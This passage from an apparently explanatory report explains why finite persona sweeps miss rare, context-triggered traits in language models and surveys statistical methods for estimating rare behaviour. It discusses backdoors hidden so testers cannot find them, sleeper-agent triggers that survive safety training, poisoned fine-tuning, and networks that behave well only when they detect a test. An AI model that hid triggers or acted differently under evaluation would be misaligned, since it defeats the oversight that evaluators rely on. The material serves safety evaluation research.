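- the individual scores, so that others can fit a different model

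## Why a trait confined to rare contexts escapes a finite sweep

A researcher can follow that whole list and still miss a trait that a model shows in very few contexts. Suppose a model gives sound medical advice to almost everyone but tells commercial divers to ignore chest pain. A sweep can reveal this only if it includes a commercial diver. Such gaps matter because models handle far more queries in deployment than in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compare test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day.

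### The chance of missing a rare trait

Suppose a network shows a trait in a fraction p of contexts, the trigger contexts, and never in any others. A researcher draws n personas independently and gives each the same question once, so each persona provides one context. A single draw misses the trait with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, the probability that all n miss it is:

(1 − p)^n

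If the trait appears in 1 context in 10,000, a sweep of 1,000 personas misses it with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%.

The number of personas needed for a 95% chance of at least one sighting is the n that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small. For p = 1/10,000, that is about 30,000 personas. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, notes that the average wait for a first sighting is shorter, at 1/p draws. But a researcher who stops at that average, after 10,000 personas, still has a 37% chance of having seen nothing.

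| The trait appears in | 1,000 personas miss it | 10,000 miss it | 30,000 miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 context in 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Many sweeps are much smaller than this. Luz de Araujo and Roth used 162 personas. With one question per persona, a sweep of that size would miss a trait that appears in 1 context in 100 about 20% of the time. Published safety tests have similar limits. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, would miss a fault with a rate of 1 in 1,000 about 59% of the time.

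### Ten replies from one persona are still one context

Asking each of the 1,000 personas for ten replies produces 10,000 replies but no new contexts. The extra replies don't help find a trait that the network always shows in a trigger context, but they help a little if the trait appears in only some of the replies in that context. The table gives the chance of missing a trait that is triggered by 1 in 10,000 contexts.

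| Design | Trait in every reply to a trigger context | Trait in one such reply in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 personas, one reply each | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 personas, ten replies each | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| 10,000 personas, one reply each | 36.8% | 90.5% |

With 1,000 personas, the chance of missing the trait is at least 90.5% however many replies are sampled, because that is the chance that the sample contains no trigger context.

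Real networks often give the same result when run again on the same prompt. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. An analyst who treated a model's 495 runs as independent would get a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for claims about new problems. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when language models judged the same item ten times, the ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

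Reports do not always make clear which unit they count. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 prompts with five responses each. On four prompts, the model gave a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But users receive individual responses, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response from it.

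Extra tasks create new contexts, but these contexts are not independent. If a trait depends only on the persona, asking each persona ten different questions will not reveal it in a sample that lacks the right persona. Adding personas also will not reveal a trait that depends only on a question missing from the sample.

### What zero sightings allow

Doctors face the same problem when nobody in a small drug trial suffers a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an exact upper limit for the true rate. They look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. For n independent patients, that rate, u, satisfies:

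(1 − u)^n = 0.05

The solution is u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. According to the drug safety article *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers first discussed the rule in 1975, and regulators now require it for side effects that a trial did not observe.

If a sweep finds no cases of a trait in 1,000 independent contexts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the trait's rate is 0.3%. At a million conversations a day, that limit corresponds to 3,000 cases a day, though the true number could be lower. A true rate of 1 in 10,000, for example, would produce 100 cases a day. To bring the upper limit down to one case a day, a researcher would need about three million independent contexts with no cases.

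The limit should be calculated from the number of contexts, but a common mistake is to use the number of replies. If each of the 1,000 personas gave ten clean replies, dividing 3 by 10,000 would give a limit of 0.03%. That is ten times too low for a trait that appears in every reply to a trigger context.

The 95% means that if the rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such sweeps would come out clean. It isn't the probability that the rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on what one believed before the sweep. Suppose somebody thinks a network is equally likely to have the trait in 1 context in 10,000 or not at all. After 1,000 clean contexts, the probability that it has the trait should drop only from 50% to 47.5%.

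### How the decomposition hides the trait

A researcher who tested every context might still overlook the trait by looking only at the network's share of the variance. Suppose network A shows the trait in a fraction p of contexts and network B never shows it. A reply scores 1 if it shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and there is no reply noise.

| | Trigger context | Any other context | Network average |
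|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 0 | p |
| Network B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Context average | 1/2 | 0 | p/2 |

Treating these two networks as the whole population of networks gives three components:

- **Network.** The two averages, p and 0, each lie p/2 from the grand mean of p/2. Their variance is therefore p²/4.
- **Context.** A score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a variance of p(1 − p). The context averages are half as large, so their variance is a quarter of that, or p(1 − p)/4.
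- **Interaction.** In a trigger context, network A's leftover is 1 − p − 1/2 + p/2 = (1 − p)/2. In any other context it is 0 − p − 0 + p/2 = −p/2. Network B's leftovers have the opposite signs. The average square is p(1 − p)²/4 + (1 − p)p²/4, which simplifies to p(1 − p)/4.

The total is p/2 − p²/4, so the network component's share is p/(2 − p), which is about p/2 when the trait is rare.

| Fraction of contexts with the trait | Network | Context | Interaction |
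|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 5.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If personas are the only part of the context that varies, the persona accounts for half of the variance in the bottom row and the network for almost none. Yet the cause lies entirely in network A's weights. Replacing A with B would remove the trait from every context, and no persona can make B show it. The context component is positive only because it is computed from averages over both networks, and A raises those averages in the trigger contexts.

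Adding more networks without the trait shifts variance from the context to the interaction. If one of ten networks has the trait in 1 context in 10,000, the interaction accounts for 90% of the variance, the context for 10% and the network for 0.009%. The interaction is therefore the component to examine for rare traits. But many sweeps cannot separate it from noise, and some, such as the ADHD sweep, leave it out of the statistical model.

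These calculations assume that the researcher knows the scores in every context. About nine in ten actual sweeps of 1,000 contexts would produce only scores of zero. Every estimated component would then be zero, leaving no variance to divide into shares.

Ordinary variation between replies also makes the trait hard to detect in ratings. Suppose replies are rated for danger from 0 to 10, and the trait raises network A's rating from 0 to 10 in 1 context in 10,000. That adds only about 0.005 to the total variance. If ordinary replies have a variance of 4, the trait contributes roughly 0.1% of the total, however dangerous those few replies are.

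### Two networks that give the same sweep

Suppose two networks give every reply the same probability in each context that a researcher samples. Any table of scores from one network was then equally likely to have come from the other, so no analysis of the table, including one based on variance components, can tell the networks apart. They may still differ in contexts outside the sample, and a finite sweep always leaves some contexts out.

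Srivastava turns this argument into a minimum error. The proof compares a safe network with one that behaves identically except in trigger contexts, which make up a fraction ε of the contexts in testing and δ of those in use. Suppose the unsafe network always misbehaves in trigger contexts and the safe one never misbehaves. After m independent test draws, any method of estimating the rate of misbehavior in use will, for at least one of the two networks, have an average error of at least:

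(δ/4) × (1 − ε)^m

If trigger contexts make up 1 in 10,000 of the tests but 1 in 10 of the conversations in use, the average error after 1,000 draws is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or 2.3 percentage points, and more sophisticated statistics cannot lower that minimum.

Testing and use can differ greatly without anyone intending it. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and sold to somebody who lives where it snows constantly. A large gap can also arise because somebody looks for the trigger. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that rare inputs become much more common when users search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

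Choosing each prompt based on earlier replies doesn't always solve the problem. If the trigger contexts are scattered without any pattern, every new prompt has the same small chance of being one of them. Real triggers may have a pattern, and a search that uses it can do much better than random sampling.

One could object that this argument applies to any test. An engineer who tests a bridge with a few loads cannot logically rule out a collapse at a load in between. She trusts the bridge because similar loads have similar effects. People who rely on sweeps similarly assume that a network behaves similarly in similar contexts. Only experiments can show how often this assumption fails.

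### Rare cues that a sweep might include

Some experiments have produced networks whose behavior can change greatly with a small change of context. These experiments build on a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training a network on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Mixing harmless examples into the training data seemed to prevent this.

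Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that standard test questions can miss misalignment that appears in narrower contexts. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, which include a message from a user who is bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Adding "in the maritime industry" to a question about making quick money raised the rate from 0% to 4.3%.

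A persona sweep could easily miss a trait that appears only in rare contexts. Suppose 1 persona in 500 involves fishing, and the network misbehaves in 8.7% of its replies under such personas. A sweep of 1,000 randomly drawn personas with one reply each would include about two fishing personas and would show no misbehavior 84% of the time. But if a fishing equipment company used the network, nearly every conversation would involve fishing.

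The researchers built these networks for an experiment and knew which cue to try because they had put it there. However, Dubiński and colleagues argue that real training data may also contain a few bad examples among many good ones. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found context-dependent misbehavior in a network that had later been trained with human feedback.

Ordinary training can produce unintended cues too. Developers train assistants on separate collections of data, each meant to teach a particular behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) shows that networks also learn accidental patterns in these collections. An automated search found unintended behaviors in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. The study also traced many failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to specific patterns in that data. This is evidence that such cues exist in widely used networks,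 but it doesn't show that they lead to serious harm.

If the sampling frame contains the cue, the remedy is to draw more personas, or to oversample the groups that might reveal a problem and weight them accordingly.

### Contexts that the sampling cannot produce

A context that the sampling procedure can never produce is outside its support, so a sweep of any size will miss it.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, the rate for the model trained with 20% insecure code was 22.3%. In a separate test, they trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat, and code-related prompts could still bring out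 the misbehavior. If a sweep always asked for plain text, drawing more personas from a bank would not reveal this misbehavior.

A sweep may also miss a trait because it omits the task that reveals it. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on good advice, such as telling researchers to keep and share their data. The models then sometimes gave similar advice about app users' private data. Their rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%, but stayed below 1% on a general test of misalignment. A sweep that used only this general test would include none of the privacy questions, even with a million personas.

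Bakman and colleagues wrote the privacy questions to resemble the training examples, which probably made the effect larger. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. Adding general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help. Adding examples from the affected domain did, but a developer must already suspect that domain to obtain them.

Tests can also differ measurably from ordinary use. Kaur compared two sets of adversarial test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. The sample of ordinary use included no deliberate attacks, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the tests represent them. Low similarity also doesn't prove that real contexts were impossible to draw. But it does mean that researchers need a reason to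 assume that a result from one set of prompts applies to another.

Sampling more personas from the same frame cannot reach contexts that the frame excludes. The researcher has to add the missing languages, tasks, formats or longer conversations to the frame, and can do this only for gaps that someone has thought of.

### Triggers that somebody has hidden

A person who trains a network may also choose the trigger so that testers will not find it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied this possibility for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval system. The company could secretly keep the ability to get almost any rejected application approved by changing a few details.

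They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone without the secret key cannot feasibly query the original and altered classifiers to find even one input on which they differ. For certain simple types of model, they proved that even full access to the weights and training data would not reveal the alteration. These results show what a malicious trainer could do to a classifier, but not that anyone has done it to a commercial language model.

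In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger was present. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behavior could persist through standard safety training. Training on examples meant to provoke the bad behavior sometimes taught the models to recognize the trigger better, so they appeared safer but kept the hidden behavior.

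A larger sample or a wider frame will not reliably reveal a hidden trigger, because whoever hides it can choose something that ordinary sampling will almost never produce. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Some of the evidence about hidden triggers therefore has to come from outside the sweep, such as from control over how the network was trained or from monitoring in use.

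### What a clean sweep does bound

An upper limit of 0.3% is still useful. Kaur argues against dismissing clean results, because they are strong evidence about common faults. If a fault's rate must be either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean prompts are about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If it must be either 0.1% or 0.05%, they are only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. A sweep of 1,000 personas can therefore rule out a frequent habit, such as flattering 1 user in 20, without showing much about a fault that affects 1 user in 10,000.

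The 0.3% limit applies only to the probability that a new context, drawn by the same procedure and given to the same network with the same settings, produces a reply that the same scorer would mark as showing the trait. Applying it to real conversations requires further assumptions. The table shows how the limit changes when each assumption fails on its own.

| Situation | Upper limit after zero sightings in 1,000 |
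|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.3% |
| The scorer notices only 80% of cases | 0.37% |
| The limits for 20 traits must all hold at once | 0.6% |
| The personas come in groups of 25 similar ones | about 1% |
| Some contexts are up to ten times as common in use | 3% |
| Any share of the contexts in use may be outside the support | no useful limit |

If the scorer misses the trait in a reply, that reply is recorded as if the trait were absent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. In a persona sweep, the researcher can test the scorer on replies known to show the trait and count how many it catches.

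Testing more traits makes it more likely that at least one limit is too low. With 20 traits and a 5% chance of error for each, this could easily happen. Allowing each limit only a 0.25% chance of error keeps the combined chance below 5%, and the rule of three then becomes roughly a rule of six.

The figure for similar personas uses a correction that Kaur describes. If personas come in groups of m and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 personas provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) supports that advice. It compared ways of calculating intervals for grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model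 that included the groups was reliable at every sample size.

The assumption about real use is the hardest to check. If no kind of context is more than ten times as common in use as in the sweep, the rate in use can be at most ten times the rate in the sweep, which gives the limit of 3%. A company with records of its customers' prompts may be able to justify a multiple like ten. No multiple is large enough for contexts that the sweep could never sample. Kaur makes the general point that test results place no upper limit on harm in use unless some assumption connects the distribution of test contexts to the distribution in use.

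The sweep's results also apply only if the network stays the same. In Bakman and colleagues' experiment, even further training on good advice introduced a fault. A related problem arises if the network can detect tests, because signs of testing are part of the context. If those signs are present throughout the sweep but absent in use, the sweep never samples the contexts the network will encounter in use.

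An upper limit on the failure rate for the whole population can be far too low for a small group within it. If ten of the 1,000 personas are commercial divers and all ten get safe advice, the 95% upper limit for divers is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. With yes/no scores, lowering that limit takes many more divers. Jones and colleagues try to estimate rarer failures from fewer contexts by measuring how likely each context is to produce a bad reply, but they also assume that test contexts and real-world contexts come from the same distribution.

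## Whether rare behavior can be estimated from ordinary samples

A context that has produced one safe reply may still carry some risk. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1 reply in 1,000 under one persona and in 1 reply in a billion under another, a sweep with one reply from each will almost certainly record two zeros. Several methods can detect this hidden difference in risk and use it to estimate the rate of a behavior that no one has yet observed. They all need more information than whether each reply showed the behavior, and that information may not be available for a behavior that switches on at a trigger.

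### Extrapolating from the riskiest contexts

Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of each query, which is the probability that one sampled reply to it shows the behavior. The few queries with the highest values often account for much of the risk in use, so the method concentrates on those. With 1,000 queries, it works as follows:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into the score −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
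2. Rank the queries. The highest score marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of these fractions.
4. Extend the line to the top 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

In this invented example, the first two rows come from a sweep of 1,000 personas and the last two from the fitted line.

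| Riskiest persona in | Probability of the behavior | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of personas adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the number of zeros in the probability. The sweep would probably contain no dangerous replies, but the forecast is that some personas in a larger population will reply dangerously one time in ten.

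The straight line is an assumption. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on these axes. Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting a Gumbel distribution, based on how language models improve with training, but they rely mainly on tests.

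They also use the line to forecast the share of queries whose probability of producing the behavior is above some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behavior. That chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce it. For 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 probability of producing the behavior, the chance is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

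Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and calculated the probability that a model would give one specific answer. They made forecasts from small sets of queries and compared those forecasts with the values in much larger sets. The alternative method fitted a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on the scale of the scores, to all the queries in the small set. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

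| Forecast | Queries used | Extreme-value method | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 50,000 queries | 100 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| Highest probability among 50,000 queries | 1,000 | 1.37 | 2.26 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 100 | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one such reply | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For estimating the highest probability, the extreme-value method had almost no advantage over the log-normal method with 100 queries, but a clear one with 1,000. The log-normal method barely improved with more data because ordinary queries dominate its fit and provide little information about the extremes. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more worrying for a developer than overestimates because they make a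 model look safer than it is.

Across all sizes, 72% of the extreme-value forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

Another experiment resembles a persona sweep. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 descriptions of an assistant, covering 21 domains, such as medicine and sales, and 15 tones, such as patient and authoritative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the model's probability of choosing the misaligned answer.

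Forecasts of the highest probability on a question were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts matter most on questions where no description in the small set had pushed the probability above one half, and there the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 against 0.18. For the share of descriptions that would push the probability above one half, the errors were 1.05 orders of magnitude, against 4.10 for the log-normal method. These are good results for forecasts made without any observed failures, but an assistant's choice between two options may not predict how it acts in an open conversation.

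### Sampling the risky contexts more often

Importance sampling takes a different approach. The researcher draws from a new distribution, the proposal, in which the behavior is more common, and then weights the results to recover the original rate:

rate = average over the new draws of (original probability ÷ new probability) × (1 if the behavior occurs, otherwise 0)

Suppose 1 persona in 10,000 is a commercial diver, and a model gives dangerous advice in half of its replies when it takes on a diver persona. The overall rate is 1 in 20,000, so an ordinary sample of 1,000 personas would probably contain no cases. If the researcher makes half of the sample divers, about 250 of the 1,000 replies will be dangerous. Each dangerous reply gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Its standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Ordinary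 sampling would need nearly seven million personas to be as precise.

This method applies the weighting of a stratified sample to a rare group, and it works because the researcher suspected divers. Suppose the network also gives dangerous advice in every reply as a tree surgeon, and 1 persona in 10,000 is a tree surgeon. The true rate is then three times as high. The sample of 1,000 has about a 95% chance of including no tree surgeon, in which case the estimate stays at 1 in 20,000 with the same small standard error.

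In 2024, Wu and Hilton posed estimating such small probabilities as a research problem for language models. They pointed out that a random sample with no cases cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 billion from one 10 billion times smaller. They chose a deliberately simple test case, which was to estimate how often random text makes a small network choose one particular token as the most probable next one. They established the true rates, between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running each network about 4.3 billion times, but allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs.

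Two of the methods used importance sampling, with a proposal distribution based on how changes to the input would raise the target token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Calculating this requires access to the network's weights.

Another method uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. It splits the activations from each ordinary sample into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

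Importance sampling was more accurate on average, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton give a reason to keep working on internal methods. If a network computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input, nobody could feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet treating the output as random would give the right probability. A planted trigger isn't random in this way, so the example shows only that estimating the probability of an output can be easier than finding an input that produces it.

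### Rare replies to a known question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a model's replies to estimate how often it would answer a fixed question harmfully. They sample from a proposal, a steered version of the same model whose activations they shift to make harmful replies more common. If the steered version gives a reply with probability 1 in 1,000 and the original gives it with probability 1 in a million, that reply gets a weight of 0.001.

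On five small open models, estimates from 1,000 steered replies generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. For sycophancy and hallucination, the method needed about 5% as many samples as ordinary sampling. That test covered two models and used 20 leading questions for each trait, because typical questions produce these traits too rarely to check the estimates.

The estimate is correct only if the steered model can produce every harmful reply the original could give. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the steered model's. Some harmful replies may still be too rare to appear in the sample, so the steering must also make the right kinds of failure common. The method requires the model's weights and a judge that recognizes the behavior.

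The estimates also vary widely with a question's wording. The researchers had another model reword 309 questions in 25 ways each, without trying to provoke harmful answers. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question to the model Phi-4, it was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be far off for another wording of the same question.

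Angell and colleagues then used 30% of these rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But a random split puts versions of nearly every question in both parts, so this test is easier than predicting the risk of new questions. In a persona sweep, the method could reveal rare replies only under personas already in the sample.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

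Event splitting writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, the chance that a reply exceeds 20,000 tokens is the chance that it exceeds 1,000 tokens multiplied by the chance that a reply over 1,000 tokens also exceeds 20,000.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. Their prompts are strings of tokens generated by a fixed random procedure. In one test of OLMo-3-7B, the estimate took three steps:

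- Of the replies to 1,000 random prompts, the longest tenth exceeded 479 tokens.
- The researchers made small changes to those 100 prompts to create more whose replies also exceeded 479 tokens. The longest tenth of the replies in this new set exceeded 992 tokens.
- They repeated the process from there, and 38.5% of the replies in the final set reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.00385. The procedure for changing the prompts is designed to preserve their relative frequencies, because otherwise the product would not apply to the original distribution.

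The method needs only prompts and replies, so the researchers could also use it on commercial models. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, would reach 20,000 tokens on about 3 prompts in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 replies, and an ordinary sample of that size would have contained about one such case. The method helped less with OLMo, because an ordinary sample of the same size would have contained about 11. The two approaches agreed in four configurations where ordinary sampling was practical. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

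Changing how the prompts were generated changed some estimates by nearly two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the estimated rate of overlong replies was 54.5% with one procedure and 0.9% with another. The researchers therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates in ordinary use.

Splitting depends on a graded score. Reply length lets a researcher rank prompts long before any reply reaches 20,000 tokens. But if every reply in the first set scores zero for dangerous advice, the researcher has no top tenth to continue from. Prompts with moderately high scores must also resemble those with extreme scores.

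### Scoring estimates close to zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to a network's activations. Their graded score is the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. They used the same small networks and target tokens as Wu and Hilton, whose importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced them. Splitting reduced this problem, but it samples activations from a fitted distribution, and the extreme ones may not correspond to any real text.

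Comparing such methods requires a way to score their errors, and squared error is a bad choice. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 1 in 10 billion, so a method that always answered zero would look excellent. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true rate q to the estimate p:

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty, which makes the average useless. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a more general loss, the integral from q to p of:

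(t − q)/(t + ε)^α

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When ε is zero, an α of 2 gives the earlier loss. Also with ε at zero, an α of 1.5 penalizes errors equally in both directions, after weighting for the size of q.

The choice of penalties changed which method performed best. With roughly equal penalties, splitting did best on two of the three networks and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method that recombines activations did best because it tended to guess too high. Someone looking for a catastrophic fault may prefer that bias, but someone with a limited budget for investigating alarms may not. The networks had at most four layers, so the ranking may not hold for modern networks.

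### A smooth tendency and a switch

In a hypothetical population, 1 persona in 10,000 is a commercial diver, and a researcher compares two invented networks. Network S, from the forecasting example, has a risk that rises smoothly from the safest personas to the riskiest. Network T gives dangerous advice in every reply as a diver and in one reply in a trillion under every other persona. The researcher tests both networks on the same 1,000 personas, which by chance don't include a diver.

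| Riskiest persona in | Network S | Network T |
|---|---|---|
| 100, measured | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a trillion |
| 1,000, measured | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| 10,000, forecast | 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion |
| 10,000, true value | 1 in 100 | every reply |

For network S, extending the trend in the sample gives the right answer. The sample from network T shows no trend, so the natural forecast is that the risk will stay at one in a trillion, which is badly wrong.

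Flat scores might make a careful researcher suspicious, but a network could match S under every ordinary persona, get the same forecast of 1 in 100, and still misbehave in every reply under the diver persona. The forecast for S is correct only because the trend in its scores continues beyond the sample, which the sample cannot confirm.

The other methods have similar trouble with network T. Importance sampling works if the proposal distribution includes plenty of divers, but then somebody must already have thought of them. Splitting would work if advice to snorkelers were slightly worse than advice to accountants, but in T it isn't. Access to activations could help if mentions of the sea shifted them towards the dangerous reply before the reply itself changed. Real triggers may not leave such traces, and none of these five studies tested its method on a network with a planted trigger.

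Evidence suggests that real networks can resemble S. In tests by Jones and colleagues, the highest scores often followed a straight line. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of their test questions, but at least one of 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74%. Many apparently safe questions therefore carried a small, measurable risk. For Olmo-3-7B, however, more than 80% of the questions produced no harmful reply even in 10,000 samples, which leaves little to extrapolate from.

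The design of these studies also favors smooth behavior. Each set of queries about a dangerous substance was meant to elicit one specific answer, so every query had some connection to the behavior. Personas from a general bank have no such common target. The fish-recipe networks that Dubiński and colleagues trained look more like T, since a mention of fishing was enough to bring out their misbehavior. But those results come from sampled answers, so the risk might have risen before the change by too little for sampling to detect.

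Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for a network that behaves well only when it detects a test. Their method, which is still a proposal, is to construct a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible real context at least a tiny probability, then estimate the rate of catastrophic behavior over that distribution. The distribution would include the trigger, but the estimator would still have to detect behavior that is extremely rare and possibly abrupt.

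### What a persona sweep would have to record

Most sweeps save a reply and a trait score, which is too little for these methods.

| Method | What the sweep must also record |
|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecast | the probability of the behavior under each persona, and each persona's chance of selection |
| Importance sampling of personas | each persona's probability in the target population and in the sample |
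| Importance sampling of replies | each reply's probability in the original network and in the steered one |
| Event splitting | a graded score for each reply, and a rule for generating similar personas in the right proportions |

Only the extreme-value forecast has been tested in a setting close to this one, on the assistant descriptions and two-choice questions. Applying the other methods to personas is a proposal.

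The forecast also works better with many replies from each of a few personas than with the usually recommended one reply from each of many, because one reply gives almost no information about a probability. With a fixed set of answers, the researcher can read the probability directly from the network's output, without sampling. Free text is harder because the same bad advice can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording understates the risk, and sampling is expensive. In their test with sampled replies, Jones and colleagues collected 100 for each query, and 500 when too few queries showed the behavior. They suggest saving money by stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the riskiest.

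The personas must come from a random sample, because a set chosen for maximum variety could make the forecast too high. Weights might correct this, but the published method doesn't use them. Near-copies are also a problem, because the ten highest scores could come from ten versions of one character.

A researcher can check the forecast by fitting the line to 1,000 personas, predicting the highest probability among the next 10,000, and then running those 10,000. An accurate prediction would support using the method at that scale, but a trigger that affects 1 persona in a million would probably not appear in either set. For a harder test, the researcher could take a network with a known trigger, make a forecast from contexts without the trigger, and compare it with the network's behavior when the trigger is present.

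Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the contexts in use differ from those in the sample. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after release, so that the forecast draws on the contexts users create.
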